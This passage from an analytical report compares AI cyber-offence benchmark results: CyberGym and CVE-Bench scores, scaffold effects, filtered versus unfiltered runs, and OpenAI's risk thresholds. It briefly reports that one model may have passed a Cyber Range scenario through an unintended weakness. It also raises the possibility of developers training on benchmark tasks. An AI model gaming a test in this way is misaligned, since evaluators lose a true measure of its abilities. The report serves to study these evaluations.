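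depthfirst's system ran on GPT-5, so the 90 percent includes a change of model. The company's own account of its development makes it possible to separate the two. Its engineers built the system in steps and measured each on 50 tasks:

| Version | Success rate on 50 tasks |
|---|---|
| Baseline scaffold, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22% |
| Baseline scaffold, GPT-5 | 30% |
| Prompt explains how the PoC will run | almost 38% |
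| Agent can add debugging output and recompile the program | 41% |
| Separate agent prepares the program for debugging | 48% |
| Main agent can hand small jobs to helper agents | 51% |

With GPT-5 throughout, the score rose from 30 to 51 percent. Replacing Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 had already added eight percentage points.

The simplest change, telling agents that the right input would crash the program, added almost eight points, one of the largest gains. The baseline prompt did not explain how the test worked, so when a plausible PoC failed to crash the program, agents often decided that the test was broken and stopped looking.

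With only 50 tasks, each task counts for two percentage points, so single steps such as the rise from 38 to 41 percent could be due to chance. The overall result is more reliable because depthfirst ran the final system on about 1,320 tasks that it hadn't used for development, which rules out the simplest kind of overfitting. But depthfirst did not report the baseline scaffold's score on those tasks, so the only evidence for the 21-point gain is from the 50 tasks.

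depthfirst's final system also worked under easier conditions than most agents. In the standard setup, an agent reads the source code and sends its inputs to a separate server. This agent ran alongside the program, could modify and rebuild it, and could test up to 50 inputs at once. The company checked every final PoC against the unmodified program, so the successes are genuine. It acknowledges in a footnote that the result is not directly comparable with those of more generic agents. It gives no cost per task.

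### Money, time and tokens

These studies limited their agents in different units, which makes their budgets hard to compare. Wang and colleagues used steps in one experiment and dollars in another. Liu and colleagues stopped their agents after 600 seconds per flaw. *CyberFactory* (2026), a study of CyberGym agents, gave every model one hour per task, and *CyberGym-E2E* allowed $10 and 90 minutes when testing models in several scaffolds. Even the same time or dollar limit allows different amounts of work, because models differ in speed and price.

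The ideal comparison would plot success rate against spending for one model in one scaffold, and Anthropic's results for Sonnet 4.5 supply two points on that curve. One attempt per task, at no more than $2, solved 28.9 percent of tasks, or at most about $7 per task solved. Thirty attempts per task, at $45 in total, solved 66.7 percent, or about $67 per task solved if all 30 are run. An attacker would stop at the first success and pay less, but the later successes are clearly much more expensive than the early ones.

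CyberEvolver's pass@k figures show success by number of attempts rather than by money spent. They are nearly flat for the zero-day prompt and still rising slowly at 16 attempts for the one-day prompt.

Using more tokens does not guarantee a better score when the scaffold also changes. On SecBench.js, CAI used about 16 times as many tokens as Cve2PoC and solved fewer tasks. On PatchEval, OpenHands used slightly more tokens than CAI and solved a third fewer tasks.

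Full curves are scarce partly because they are expensive to produce. One model's 30 attempts at a task cost $45, so running all 1,507 CyberGym tasks this way would cost about $68,000. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) reports using about 100 hours of computing for ten CyberGym tasks and estimates that the whole suite would take around a hundred times as much. Small subsets can be good substitutes. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a report on training models for hacking tasks, describes building a 200-task subset of CyberGym on which four open models scored within one point of their results on the full suite.

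### Whether scaffold gains shrink as models improve

depthfirst argues that gains from scaffolds and gains from models add up. Its evidence is that Anthropic reported 50 percent on CyberGym for Claude Opus 4.5 soon after depthfirst's own test, and that depthfirst could build its system on that model as well. That is a prediction, because the company had not yet done so. The same event also fits the opposite view, since a new model in its developer's scaffold had almost caught up with months of engineering around an older one.

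A test with a later model is more informative. In *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), NVIDIA's researchers compared scaffolds for GPT-5.5 on CyberGym Level 1:

| Scaffold for GPT-5.5 | Internet access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | blocked | 64.9% |
| Codex with instructions for submitting PoCs | open | 83.5% |
| OpenAI Daybreak | unknown | 85.6% |
| NOOA, NVIDIA's own scaffold | blocked | 86.8% |

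The gap between plain Codex and NOOA is 21.9 points, about the same as the 21 points that depthfirst gained with GPT-5, so scaffolds added about as many points for the newer model, GPT-5.5. But most of the gap disappears when Codex receives instructions on CyberGym's submission format. That version also had internet access, which could have helped it look up answers, so it is uncertain how much the instructions helped. If they account for most of the gain, much of what a scaffold adds for GPT-5.5 is an explanation of the test's rules, and an elaborate scaffold adds about three points more.

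NVIDIA has an interest in NOOA's success. Its blog post promoting the scaffold, *Six Agent Harness Capabilities for Higher Model Performance*, says that the company used no steering specific to cybersecurity and checked every run for cheating with a set of rules. The post also describes code that checks whether a crash matches the reported flaw and recurs on a second run. This code suits CyberGym particularly well, so NOOA was not a purely general scaffold in this test.

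A model that solves 65 percent of CyberGym Level 1 tasks can't double its score, so relative gains must shrink as scores rise, even if scaffolds stay equally useful. depthfirst later wrote that the benchmark's practical ceiling is below 100 percent, because some failures come from mismatched descriptions or faulty tests.

Scores on CVE-Bench stayed below 50 percent in the CyberEvolver tests, which leaves more room for improvement, and the gains there show no clear link with the strength of the model. With the zero-day prompt, revised scaffolds added 17.5 points for both Kimi-K2.5, the strongest of the four models, and Qwen3-235B, which had tied for the lowest score after 16 plain attempts. But the four models are similar in ability, so a trend across generations might not show up among them.

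The evidence suggests that a poor scaffold still lowers a strong model's score by many points, but that on CyberGym Level 1 recent models do nearly as well with a general tool and clear instructions as with a specialised one. Finding out whether this holds for harder tasks requires experiments that vary the model and the scaffold together. *ExploitBench* (2026), a suite for building working exploits, suits this question because it runs each model in a plain common scaffold, with coaching during the run, and in the model developer's own command-line tool.

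### The size of each effect

The table gathers the main comparisons. The rows use different suites, models and graders, so the effects cannot be added together or ranked precisely.

| What changed | Study | Success rate, before and after | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort, minimal to high | Wang and colleagues | 7.7% to 22.0% | GPT-5, 300 CyberGym tasks; three other models gained little |
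| One attempt to 30 | Anthropic | 28.9% to 66.7% | Sonnet 4.5, CyberGym; $2 limit, then about $45 per task |
| One attempt to 16, zero-day prompt | *CyberEvolver* | 14.9% to 16.9% | CVE-Bench v2.1, average of four models |
| One attempt to 16, one-day prompt | *CyberEvolver* | 18.9% to 30.6% | as above |
| Fixed scaffold to revised scaffold, zero-day prompt | *CyberEvolver* | 16.9% to 30.6% | as above, up to 16 attempts each |
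| Fixed scaffold to revised scaffold, one-day prompt | *CyberEvolver* | 30.6% to 37.5% | as above, up to 16 attempts each |
| Best of four scaffolds to all four combined | Wang and colleagues | about 9% to 18.4% | GPT-4.1, CyberGym, about $2 per task for each scaffold |
| CAI to Cve2PoC | Liu and colleagues | 71.6% to 82.9% on SecBench.js, 33.9% to 54.3% on PatchEval | DeepSeek-V3.2, the team's own grader |
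| One agent to a team | *AXE* | 17.5% to 30.0% | GPT-4o, CVE-Bench, pass@5, source code and location given |
| Baseline to depthfirst's scaffold | depthfirst | 30% to 51% | GPT-5, 50 CyberGym tasks, agent can rebuild the program |
| Codex to NOOA | *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* | 64.9% to 86.8% | GPT-5.5, CyberGym Level 1, internet access blocked |
| Codex with submission instructions to NOOA | *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* | 83.5% to 86.8% | as above, except that Codex had internet access |

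## CyberGym scores published by model developers

Most of the rise in CyberGym scores, from about 20 percent to above 80 percent, comes from results that AI companies published for their own models. These results cover newer models than the academic tests do, and many appear when a model is released. But each company chooses its own scaffold, budget and settings, and in the experiments by depthfirst and NVIDIA, such choices changed a score by more than 20 points.

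### Scores for closed models

Anthropic publishes CyberGym scores in its system cards, the reports it releases with new models. In June 2026, OpenAI reported scores of 85.6 percent for GPT-5.5-Cyber and 81.8 percent for GPT-5.5 in *Daybreak* (2026), an announcement about its programme for supplying models to security teams.

The table's figures for four models are second-hand. The GPT-5.4 and Mythos 5 scores come from a table in a news report, The Decoder's *OpenAI says new GPT-5.5-Cyber outperforms Anthropic's Mythos on cybersecurity benchmark*. The GPT-5.6 Sol score comes from TrendAI, and both Opus 4.6 scores come from other people's accounts of what Anthropic published. "By" marks a score that appears in a document published after the model was released.

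| Model | Date | Score | Given by | Stated conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | autumn 2025 | 28.9% | Anthropic | one attempt per task, $2 limit |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 50.6% | Anthropic | 1,505 tasks, average of five runs |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 67%, later 73.8% | Anthropic, second-hand | one attempt per task |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | by April 2026 | 65.2% | Anthropic | 1,507 tasks, one attempt each |
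| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 83.1% | Anthropic | 1,507 tasks, one attempt each |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 73.1% | Anthropic | 1,507 tasks, one attempt each, safeguards disabled |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 78.8% | Anthropic | 1,507 tasks, one attempt each, safeguards disabled |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 83.8% | The Decoder | none |
| GPT-5.4 | by June 2026 | 79.0% | The Decoder | none |
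| GPT-5.5 | by June 2026 | 81.8% | OpenAI | "single-model" |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | June 2026 | 85.6% | OpenAI | "single-model" |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | mid-2026 | 84.5% | TrendAI | none |

The Opus 4.5 score has the most detailed description. Anthropic ran the suite five times and averaged the results, with extended thinking off, a context window of 200,000 tokens and a "think" tool that let the model reason between steps. It did not report a limit on cost or steps. The suite had 1,505 tasks in that test and 1,507 in later ones, which can change a score by about a tenth of a percentage point at most. The Opus 4.5 system card counts a CTF puzzle as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeds, so it reports pass@1 for CyberGym and pass@30 for CTF puzzles.

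OpenAI's announcement gives much less detail. It omits the number of attempts and tasks, the scaffold, and whether safeguards were on. It also doesn't name the CyberGym level, though a test of reproducing known vulnerabilities is presumably Level 1. "Single-model" probably means that no second model helped.

NVIDIA's comparison of scaffolds for GPT-5.5 included a row for "OpenAI Daybreak" at 85.6 percent. Daybreak is an access programme, and OpenAI reports 85.6 percent for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a separately updated model, so that row doesn't show the effect of a scaffold. For plain GPT-5.5, OpenAI reports 81.8 percent. This is close to the 83.5 percent that NVIDIA lists for Codex with submission instructions and 17 points above Codex without them, so OpenAI probably gave its agent similar help.

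### The Claude model that scored 73.1 percent

Claude Opus 4.7 scored 73.1 percent, according to Anthropic's system card for its successor, Opus 4.8. The Decoder attributes this score to "Claude Opus 4", apparently shortening "Opus 4.7". Opus 4 dates from May 2025, the same month as Sonnet 4, which solved 17.9 percent of the tasks in the original paper, so such a high score for Opus 4 would be very hard to believe.

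Anthropic has reported two CyberGym scores for Opus 4.6. Third-party notes on the system card for Mythos Preview list 67 percent, while the chart Anthropic published with Opus 4.7, about a week after announcing Mythos Preview, shows 73.8 percent. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap of seven points (about 100 tasks), because the standard error is a little over one point. Anthropic must have changed how it ran the test, for instance by giving the agent a larger budget or a better scaffold.

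Opus 4.7 scored about six points above its predecessor's first figure and 0.7 points below the second. The 0.7-point difference is within the noise.

Other comparisons may also mix old and new settings. The CyberGym scores for Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview in the Opus 4.8 system card are the same as in April. Anthropic says there that it reran both models on a different test, exploits for the Firefox browser, and that those scores shifted slightly, but it doesn't say whether it reran them on CyberGym. If it didn't, Mythos Preview's lead over the newer Opus models could be larger than the reported 83.1 to 78.8.

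### What customers get

Anthropic's scores for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 come from runs with safeguards disabled. The company also ran both models with its strictest cyber filters on:

| Model | Safeguards disabled | Safeguards on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.1% | 7.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.8% | 1.0% |

With the filters on, Opus 4.8 solved about 15 of the 1,507 tasks and Opus 4.7 solved about 107. Opus 4.8 is better at reproducing flaws, but the filters make it less useful than Opus 4.7 to ordinary customers who want to do so. Security professionals who need Opus 4.7 for legitimate work can apply to Anthropic for verification.

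A model can still refuse requests when the filters are off. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) separates the effects of filters and model refusals on a set of advanced requests, such as building chains of exploits or bypassing authentication. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of them with OpenAI's filters on and 2.0 percent with the filters removed for approved defenders. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less, completed 95.0 percent, so nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's refusals came from its own training.

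CyberGym's tasks are milder, since they require only an input that crashes an old version of a program. If TrendAI's figure of 84.5 percent is right, GPT-5.6 Sol can have refused no more than 15.5 percent of them. Still, a model described as having "safeguards disabled" can retain trained refusals, so some of its failures may be refusals rather than a lack of skill. A developer could show how many were refusals by publishing the refusal rate next to the score.

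### Gains from one model to the next

The next table compares each model with a predecessor from the same company. The last column shows how much of the predecessor's failure rate the new model eliminated. Point gains are a poor measure of improvement near the top of the scale, because a model at 80 percent can rise by at most 20 points.

| From | To | Gain in points | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
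| Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | 36.3 | 51% |
| Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6, first figure | about 16 | about 33% |
| Opus 4.6, second figure | Opus 4.7 | −0.7 | −3% |
| Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | 5.7 | 21% |
| Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | 0.7 | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | 2.8 | 13% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.7 | 15% |

The CyberGym scores of Anthropic's Opus models rose from 50.6 percent in November 2025 to 78.8 percent in May 2026, an average of about nine points for each of three releases. The increase is large even allowing for Anthropic's change of method during that period.

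The largest increase, from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, is also the least certain, because Sonnet 4.5 had a limit of $2 per task and Anthropic states no limit for Sonnet 4.6. The 11-point increase from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 is uncertain for a similar reason. According to depthfirst, Anthropic credited "more effective scaffolding" for the improvement on the original paper's results.

Sonnet 4.5 scored 66.7 percent with 30 attempts per task. About five months later, Opus 4.6 reached roughly the same score with one attempt per task. An attacker or defender who had needed dozens of runs could now expect similar results from one, but the saving in money is unknown because Anthropic did not give the cost of the Opus 4.6 run.

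OpenAI's gains on CyberGym depend heavily on which GPT-5 score is used as the baseline. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort reached 22.0 percent in the original paper's OpenHands runs. Wizwand's *Security Analysis on CyberGym*, a ranking page from February 2026, lists GPT-5 with high effort at 39.4 percent, also in OpenHands, and GPT-5 with medium effort at 60.2 percent in another scaffold, SageAgent. GPT-5.4's score of 79.0 percent is therefore 19 to 57 points higher than GPT-5's. Only the 19-point gain compares GPT-5.4 with GPT-5 in a strong setup, and SageAgent may have had advantages that OpenAI's own test lacked.

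Recent gains from one model to the next are small. Mythos 5 solved about 11 more tasks than Mythos Preview, a difference that could be due to chance. Each of the two gains between successive GPT models is about two standard errors, so both are probably real if all three runs used the same settings, which nobody has shown.

Models with similarly high CyberGym scores can also differ greatly at writing exploits. Opus 4.8 trails Mythos Preview by 4.3 points on CyberGym, but in Anthropic's Firefox test, which requires a working exploit, Mythos Preview succeeded in 70.8 percent of 250 trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8 percent. Conversely, Opus 4.8 beat Opus 4.7 by 5.7 points on CyberGym, but Anthropic judged the two roughly equal at finding and exploiting flaws in open-source programs without being told where to look. A gain on Level 1 is good evidence that a model has become better at reproducing described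 flaws, but weaker evidence that it has become better at writing working exploits or at finding and exploiting flaws without a description of them.

### The delay before open-weight models caught up

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The delay between a closed model's published score and the first open-weight model to match it gives a rough idea of how long a developer can keep a skill scarce by restricting access. Government institutes estimate this delay separately for that reason.

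In June 2026, the ranking site LLM Stats listed GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open-weight model on CyberGym, at 68.7 percent. Opus 4.5 scored 50.6 percent in November 2025, so open-weight models took at most seven months to match it. They took at most four months to match the first figure for Opus 4.6, which GLM-5.1 slightly exceeded, but had not reached the second figure, 73.8 percent. The highest-scoring closed model at the time, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was about 17 points ahead of GLM-5.1.

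Several higher figures are in circulation for open-weight models that came out by September 2026. They are 84.5 percent for GLM-5.3, 88.1 percent for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 95.1 percent for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash. All three are unconfirmed, as is a figure of 43.2 percent for the earlier GLM-5, and readers should treat any delay calculated from them as provisional. (The same goes for 43.5 percent for Meta's closed model Muse Spark, which would put it far behind its American rivals.)

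| Closed score to match | Open-weight model | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, 50.6%, November 2025 | GLM-5.1, 68.7%, by June 2026 | at most 7 months |
| Opus 4.6, about 67%, February 2026 | GLM-5.1, 68.7%, by June 2026 | at most 4 months |
| Mythos Preview, 83.1%, April 2026 | GLM-5.3, 84.5%, by September 2026, unconfirmed | at most 5 months |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, 85.6%, June 2026 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 88.1%, by September 2026, unconfirmed | at most 3 months |

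If the September figures are correct, open-weight models reached each score level a few months after closed models, and by autumn the best open-weight scores were higher than every closed score in the first table. An open-weight model scoring 95.1 percent would fail about 74 tasks, compared with roughly 217 for GPT-5.5-Cyber.

Open models may be further behind closed ones in real ability than their CyberGym scores suggest. A model matches another on CyberGym when it solves as many Level 1 tasks, and the Firefox results show that this can be a poor guide to whether it can produce working exploits. The open and closed scores also come from different companies, which tested under different conditions. The seven-point revision to Opus 4.6's score is enough to change whether GLM-5.1 had caught up with it.

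### Why open-weight models can report higher scores

Companies with far less computing power are unlikely to have simply built better hacking models than Anthropic and OpenAI. Two of the three highest open-weight scores also belong to "Flash" models, a name developers usually give to their smaller and cheaper models. Other explanations are more likely, and several could apply at once.

A developer could raise a model's CyberGym score by training it on similar tasks. ARVO, the public archive that supplied most of CyberGym's flaws, holds nearly 4,800 others of the same kind, many already in containers with a crash to reproduce. The model could practise on these by trial and error, with the crash as the reward, without using any CyberGym tasks. That wouldn't be cheating, and the model would become better at reproducing memory errors, but its CyberGym score would overstate its skill at other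 kinds of security work. Because the CyberGym tasks are public, a developer could also train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the score would then partly measure memorization.

The scores are high enough to give some reason to suspect one or the other. If about 4 percent of CyberGym's descriptions are too vague to locate the flaw, as the experts' check suggested, an agent that solved every other task would score about 96 percent. A small model that came within a point of that on a single attempt would have failed almost none of the other tasks, including those with long, complicated inputs that most agents had failed a year earlier. depthfirst says that several companies now claim more than 90 percent, and that a difference between 90 and 95 percent may reflect optimisation for the benchmark more than better security skills. depthfirst sells a competing system, but it has also published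 its own CyberGym results, so it has little to gain from discrediting the benchmark.

Closed developers have been limiting the cyber abilities of some models. Anthropic says it experimented with ways to reduce these abilities selectively while training Opus 4.7. Consistent with this, Opus 4.7 improved on Opus 4.6 in general software engineering but, on Anthropic's revised figures, not on CyberGym. In his commentary *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz likewise says that this later Anthropic model is weaker at cyber offence "in part by avoiding relevant training".

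By contrast, OpenAI offers separate models for vetted defenders. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which is more capable and more permissive than the general-purpose flagship GPT-5.5, scored 3.8 points higher on CyberGym. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the gain came from greater skill and how much from fewer refusals.

Differences in scaffolds and number of attempts could produce a ten-point gap between two equally capable models. Wizwand's two entries for GPT-5 differ by 21 points, and the one with less reasoning effort has the higher score. Thirty attempts without a cost limit raised Sonnet 4.5's score by 38 points. An open-weight score published without its scaffold and number of attempts can't be ranked against Anthropic's pass@1 figures.

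Filters can't explain why Anthropic's published scores for its recent Opus models are lower than an open-weight model's, because those scores come from runs without the filters. Refusals could explain the gap only if they were trained into the models themselves. Refusals and filters are decisive for outsiders who want to run the test, however. The public versions of closed models refuse or block most of this work, as the 1.0 percent for Opus 4.8 shows, whereas anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without filters.

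The models compared also differ in age. The highest score in the table for a closed model dates from June 2026, and the open-weight models' scores date from up to three months later.

### Which scores developers choose to publish

Developers choose which results to publish, and they may be dropping CyberGym from their announcements as scores approach the maximum. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6-Cyber in August 2026, it published results on ExploitGym, ExploitBench and three internal tests, but no CyberGym score. The published CyberGym scores may therefore not include the strongest closed model.

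OpenAI more likely omitted the score because CyberGym no longer separated its models than because it wanted to hide a poor result. GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-5.6 Sol are 1.1 points apart on CyberGym. The earlier step from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.5-Cyber added 3.8 points on CyberGym and 13.6 points on ExploitGym. OpenAI also reported poor results in the same announcement, saying that GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding vulnerabilities and writing them up, and worse on ExploitBench under the standard limit of 300 turns.

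A company can also leave CyberGym out of its published results when its model does badly, and nobody would notice. An average of published scores therefore overstates how well a typical new model does. The June list on LLM Stats averaged 70 percent but covered only seven models. It ranked Mythos Preview first at 83.1 percent, although OpenAI claimed 85.6 percent before the end of that month. Ranking sites that collect developers' claims lack the scores that developers leave out, and they can be slow to add new ones.

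These figures are safest to compare within one company's document. Anthropic's statement that Opus 4.8 scored 5.7 points more than Opus 4.7 is reasonably reliable because both models were tested on the same 1,507 tasks with safeguards disabled. A ranking that puts GPT-5.5-Cyber 1.8 points ahead of Mythos 5 is not reliable, since neither score was published with the scaffold or number of attempts used.

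Tests by outsiders can remove some of these problems. Vals AI runs the models it tests in one scaffold, mini-swe-agent, and uses flaws that became available after the period CyberGym covers, but keeps CyberGym's grading rule for PoCs. A model that had memorised CyberGym's tasks would lose that advantage on the newer flaws, and a developer's specialised scaffold would no longer help. But a model that had practised on thousands of other OSS-Fuzz crashes would keep most of its advantage, because the newer flaws are of the same type. In Vals AI's separate test of patches, the agent must repair the program so that it still compiles, no longer fails on the original PoC, and behaves like the maintainers' fixed version on hidden inputs.

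## How developers used the scores to judge risk

Developers also use benchmark scores to decide how strictly to safeguard a model. OpenAI does this under its Preparedness Framework, a policy that assigns capability levels in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Models at the High level need extra safeguards before release, and those at Critical, the next level up, also need them during development.

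Under OpenAI's definition, a model is High in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that stop attackers from working at scale, either by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. The definition contains no score, so OpenAI has to choose tests and decide what their results imply. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published in February, shows how the company did this for the first model it treated as High, using three tests that included CVE-Bench.

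Because of this level, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored traffic for risky use, sent some of that traffic to a less capable model, and asked frequent users of the riskier cyber functions to verify their identity.

### Three skills and three tests

OpenAI reviewed past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently. It chose one test for each skill.

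| Test | Skill | How OpenAI counts success | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional CTF puzzles | Finding and exploiting flaws | pass@12, from 16 runs per puzzle | same as GPT-5.3-Codex | same as GPT-5.2-Codex |
| CVE-Bench | Consistency | pass@1, averaged over 3 runs per task | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range | Attacks from start to finish | at least one success in 16 trials per scenario | 53% | 80% |

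The CTF puzzles are public contest problems that OpenAI's security expert rated professional level. Each requires at least two exploitation steps in a row. Cyber Range is OpenAI's simulated network, with 15 scenarios in this version. In a typical scenario, the model breaks into a web server, steals valid credentials and uses them to reach other machines.

OpenAI used version 1.0 of CVE-Bench with the zero-day prompt, which does not describe the flaw. The agent had no source code and had to probe each web application from outside. OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 tasks because it had trouble moving the other six to its own infrastructure.

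OpenAI measured single attempts because a model that succeeds on the first try is cheaper to use and may escape defenders who watch for many repeated attempts. OpenAI's security experts considered the vulnerabilities "relatively straightforward", so the test measures how reliably a model handles easy flaws and doesn't show whether it can handle hard ones.

A score of 90 percent is far above both the 8 percent that GPT-4o scored at pass@1 with the same type of prompt a year earlier and the 13 to 18 percent that the four models in *CyberEvolver* reached on single attempts. The *CyberEvolver* models ran on version 2.1 with a limit of 30 steps, while OpenAI states no step limit for its test. Version 1.0 also has scoring faults that may have raised results. The gap therefore reflects both better models and easier conditions, and no published run separates the two.

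The six missing tasks matter less. GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored about 77 percent on the full suite if it had failed all six and about 92 percent if it had solved them all.

### Why three points accompanied a change of level

On CVE-Bench, each model made 102 attempts, three at each of 34 tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex's score of 90 percent is about 92 successes, and its predecessor's 87 percent is about 89. Even if all the attempts were independent, the standard error of this 3-point gap would be about 4.5 points, so the results don't show that GPT-5.3-Codex was more reliable. OpenAI calls the two scores comparable, but it also takes the small difference as a possible sign of greater consistency.

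The CTF scores did not change either. Most of the difference came from Cyber Range, where passes rose from 8 to 12 of 15 scenarios. Four scenarios were new, and GPT-5.3-Codex passed two of them while GPT-5.2-Codex passed none. In one of these, the model had to notice that a server was running a modified program, find a copy of the program, work out its flaw and attack the server. Earlier models had succeeded only when OpenAI gave them memory addresses needed for the attack.

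GPT-5.2-Codex beat its successor on one scenario, Leaked Token, but it may not have passed in the intended way. OpenAI discovered an unintended weakness in the scenario around the time of the GPT-5.2-Codex release and later patched it.

A rise from 8 to 12 of Cyber Range's 15 scenarios is a better reason for a new risk level than three extra successes on CVE-Bench, though 15 scenarios is still a small sample. A model also passes a scenario if it succeeds in just one of 16 trials, so Cyber Range shows whether a model can complete a scenario, not how often it does.

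OpenAI's explanation of why GPT-5.2-Codex missed the High level is harder to reconcile with these figures. OpenAI says the model lacked the required "operational consistency", the skill it uses CVE-Bench to measure. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87 percent on that test and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90 percent, which suggests that the threshold lies between those scores. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published a month later, reports that GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.3-Codex on CVE-Bench and still met every threshold. If CVE-Bench scores determine whether a model meets the consistency threshold, that threshold lies in a gap of less than three points, which is smaller than the test's sampling error.

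OpenAI may instead have meant consistency in a broader sense and judged it partly from Cyber Range, since it describes the GPT-5.3-Codex results there as a sign of improved "operational consistency". The Cyber Range threshold would then lie between GPT-5.2-Codex's 53 percent, which fell short, and GPT-5.4's 73 percent, which was enough. That margin is more sensible, but OpenAI gives no numerical threshold for any of the three tests, so readers cannot tell which reading is right.

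Pass@1 is also an imperfect measure of consistency. A model that solved 31 of the 34 tasks every time and never solved the other three would average 91 percent. A model with a 90 percent chance of solving each task would have nearly the same average but would solve only about 25 tasks in all three runs. An attacker would care about the difference, because only the first model is perfectly predictable. OpenAI could have distinguished the two cases by reporting how many tasks the model solved in all three runs.

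Outside tests from the same period gave little support for a jump. Irregular, a security company that evaluates models for AI developers, measured average success rates on its own challenges:

| Irregular's challenge type | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 100% | 68% | 86% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 80% | 75% | 72% |
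| Evading detection | 53% | 52% | 53% |

GPT-5.3-Codex also solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long, multi-stage attacks. GPT-5.2 Thinking had solved one. The comparison is imperfect because Irregular ran GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's command-line tool and at least one of the older models in its own scaffold. Still, Irregular's results alone gave no reason to place GPT-5.3-Codex at a higher level than earlier models.

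### Why passing all three tests was not enough

OpenAI says that excelling on all three tests is "necessary but not sufficient" for High capability, because each test leaves out something that a serious attack requires:

- CTF puzzles have attack paths planned in advance and test isolated skills. They do not require a model to run a campaign over messy real data while its opponents adapt.
- CVE-Bench covers only web applications. OpenAI considers flaws of this kind less relevant to major operations than flaws in operating systems.
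- Cyber Range has no defenders who might notice an intrusion and interrupt it, and its networks contain less clutter than real ones, so the right path is easier to find.

OpenAI uses what it calls "canary thresholds" to rule out that a model has reached its High level. If a model misses any of them, OpenAI concludes that it is not High, after a review by its Safety Advisory Group that also considers other evidence. OpenAI treats a model that passes them all as High because it can't rule out that it is. It says it has no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex reached the level.

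Passing the tests doesn't prove that a model is High, but OpenAI treats a model that passes as though it were. The rule is cautious, and while a model's true level is uncertain, the burden falls on the company and its legitimate customers, who face more checks. Its weakness is that once a model passes every test the developer has, the developer needs harder tests to determine its level, and by February 2026 both models in the comparison were already near the top of CVE-Bench.

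### CVE-Bench from 2025 to its retirement

OpenAI was already using CVE-Bench by November 2025, when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the same three types of test. The model scored 80 percent, compared with 53 percent for GPT-5-Codex. OpenAI said the model did not reach High but that it was preparing for models that would. GPT-5.2-Codex then scored 87 percent, with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a close second, according to VentureBeat. GPT-5.2-Codex also fell short of High.

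The table follows the test through the later cards. All the Cyber Range figures are for the expanded set of 15 scenarios.

| Model | CVE-Bench | Cyber Range | Level in cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 80% | 60% | below High |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 87% | 53% | below High |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 90% | 80% | treated as High |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | below GPT-5.3-Codex | 73% | treated as High |
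| GPT-5.5 | slightly above earlier models | 93% | High, Critical ruled out |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | slightly above earlier models | not listed | High, Critical ruled out |
| GPT-6 Astra | retired as saturated | not listed | Critical |

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did better than GPT-5.2-Codex on Cyber Range but worse on CVE-Bench. GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.3-Codex on both tests, but was also rated High. In practice, once one model had reached High, each new flagship model received that rating by default, and small differences in score no longer affected it.

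From GPT-5.5 onward, the open question was whether a model had reached the Critical level. CVE-Bench could not help answer it, because models already scored close to the maximum and OpenAI regards the benchmark's vulnerabilities as easy. OpenAI kept CVE-Bench in the GPT-5.5 card but added VulnLMP, which tests whether a model can find unknown flaws in widely used, hardened software, including browsers. The model searches for days at a time and pursues many lines of investigation in parallel.

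VulnLMP's grading is much stricter than CyberGym's, where triggering the right crash is enough. In VulnLMP, a crash counts only as a lead, and the model must then show that the flaw has a real effect on security. GPT-5.5 found credible memory errors and in some cases gained partial control of the program, but it did not build a complete working attack. OpenAI used this failure to rule out a Critical rating. It said the model's main weakness was judging which leads deserved more work, rather than finding enough leads.

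By the time of GPT-5.6, the professional CTF puzzles were no longer useful either, so OpenAI replaced them with 63 puzzles that GPT-5.3-Codex had rarely solved. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 96.7 percent of the new set. CVE-Bench remained one of two tests for High, with the same 34 tasks and the same prompt, but Cyber Range no longer appeared in the list. OpenAI added ExploitBench, ExploitGym and SEC-Bench Pro for information only, without setting thresholds for them.

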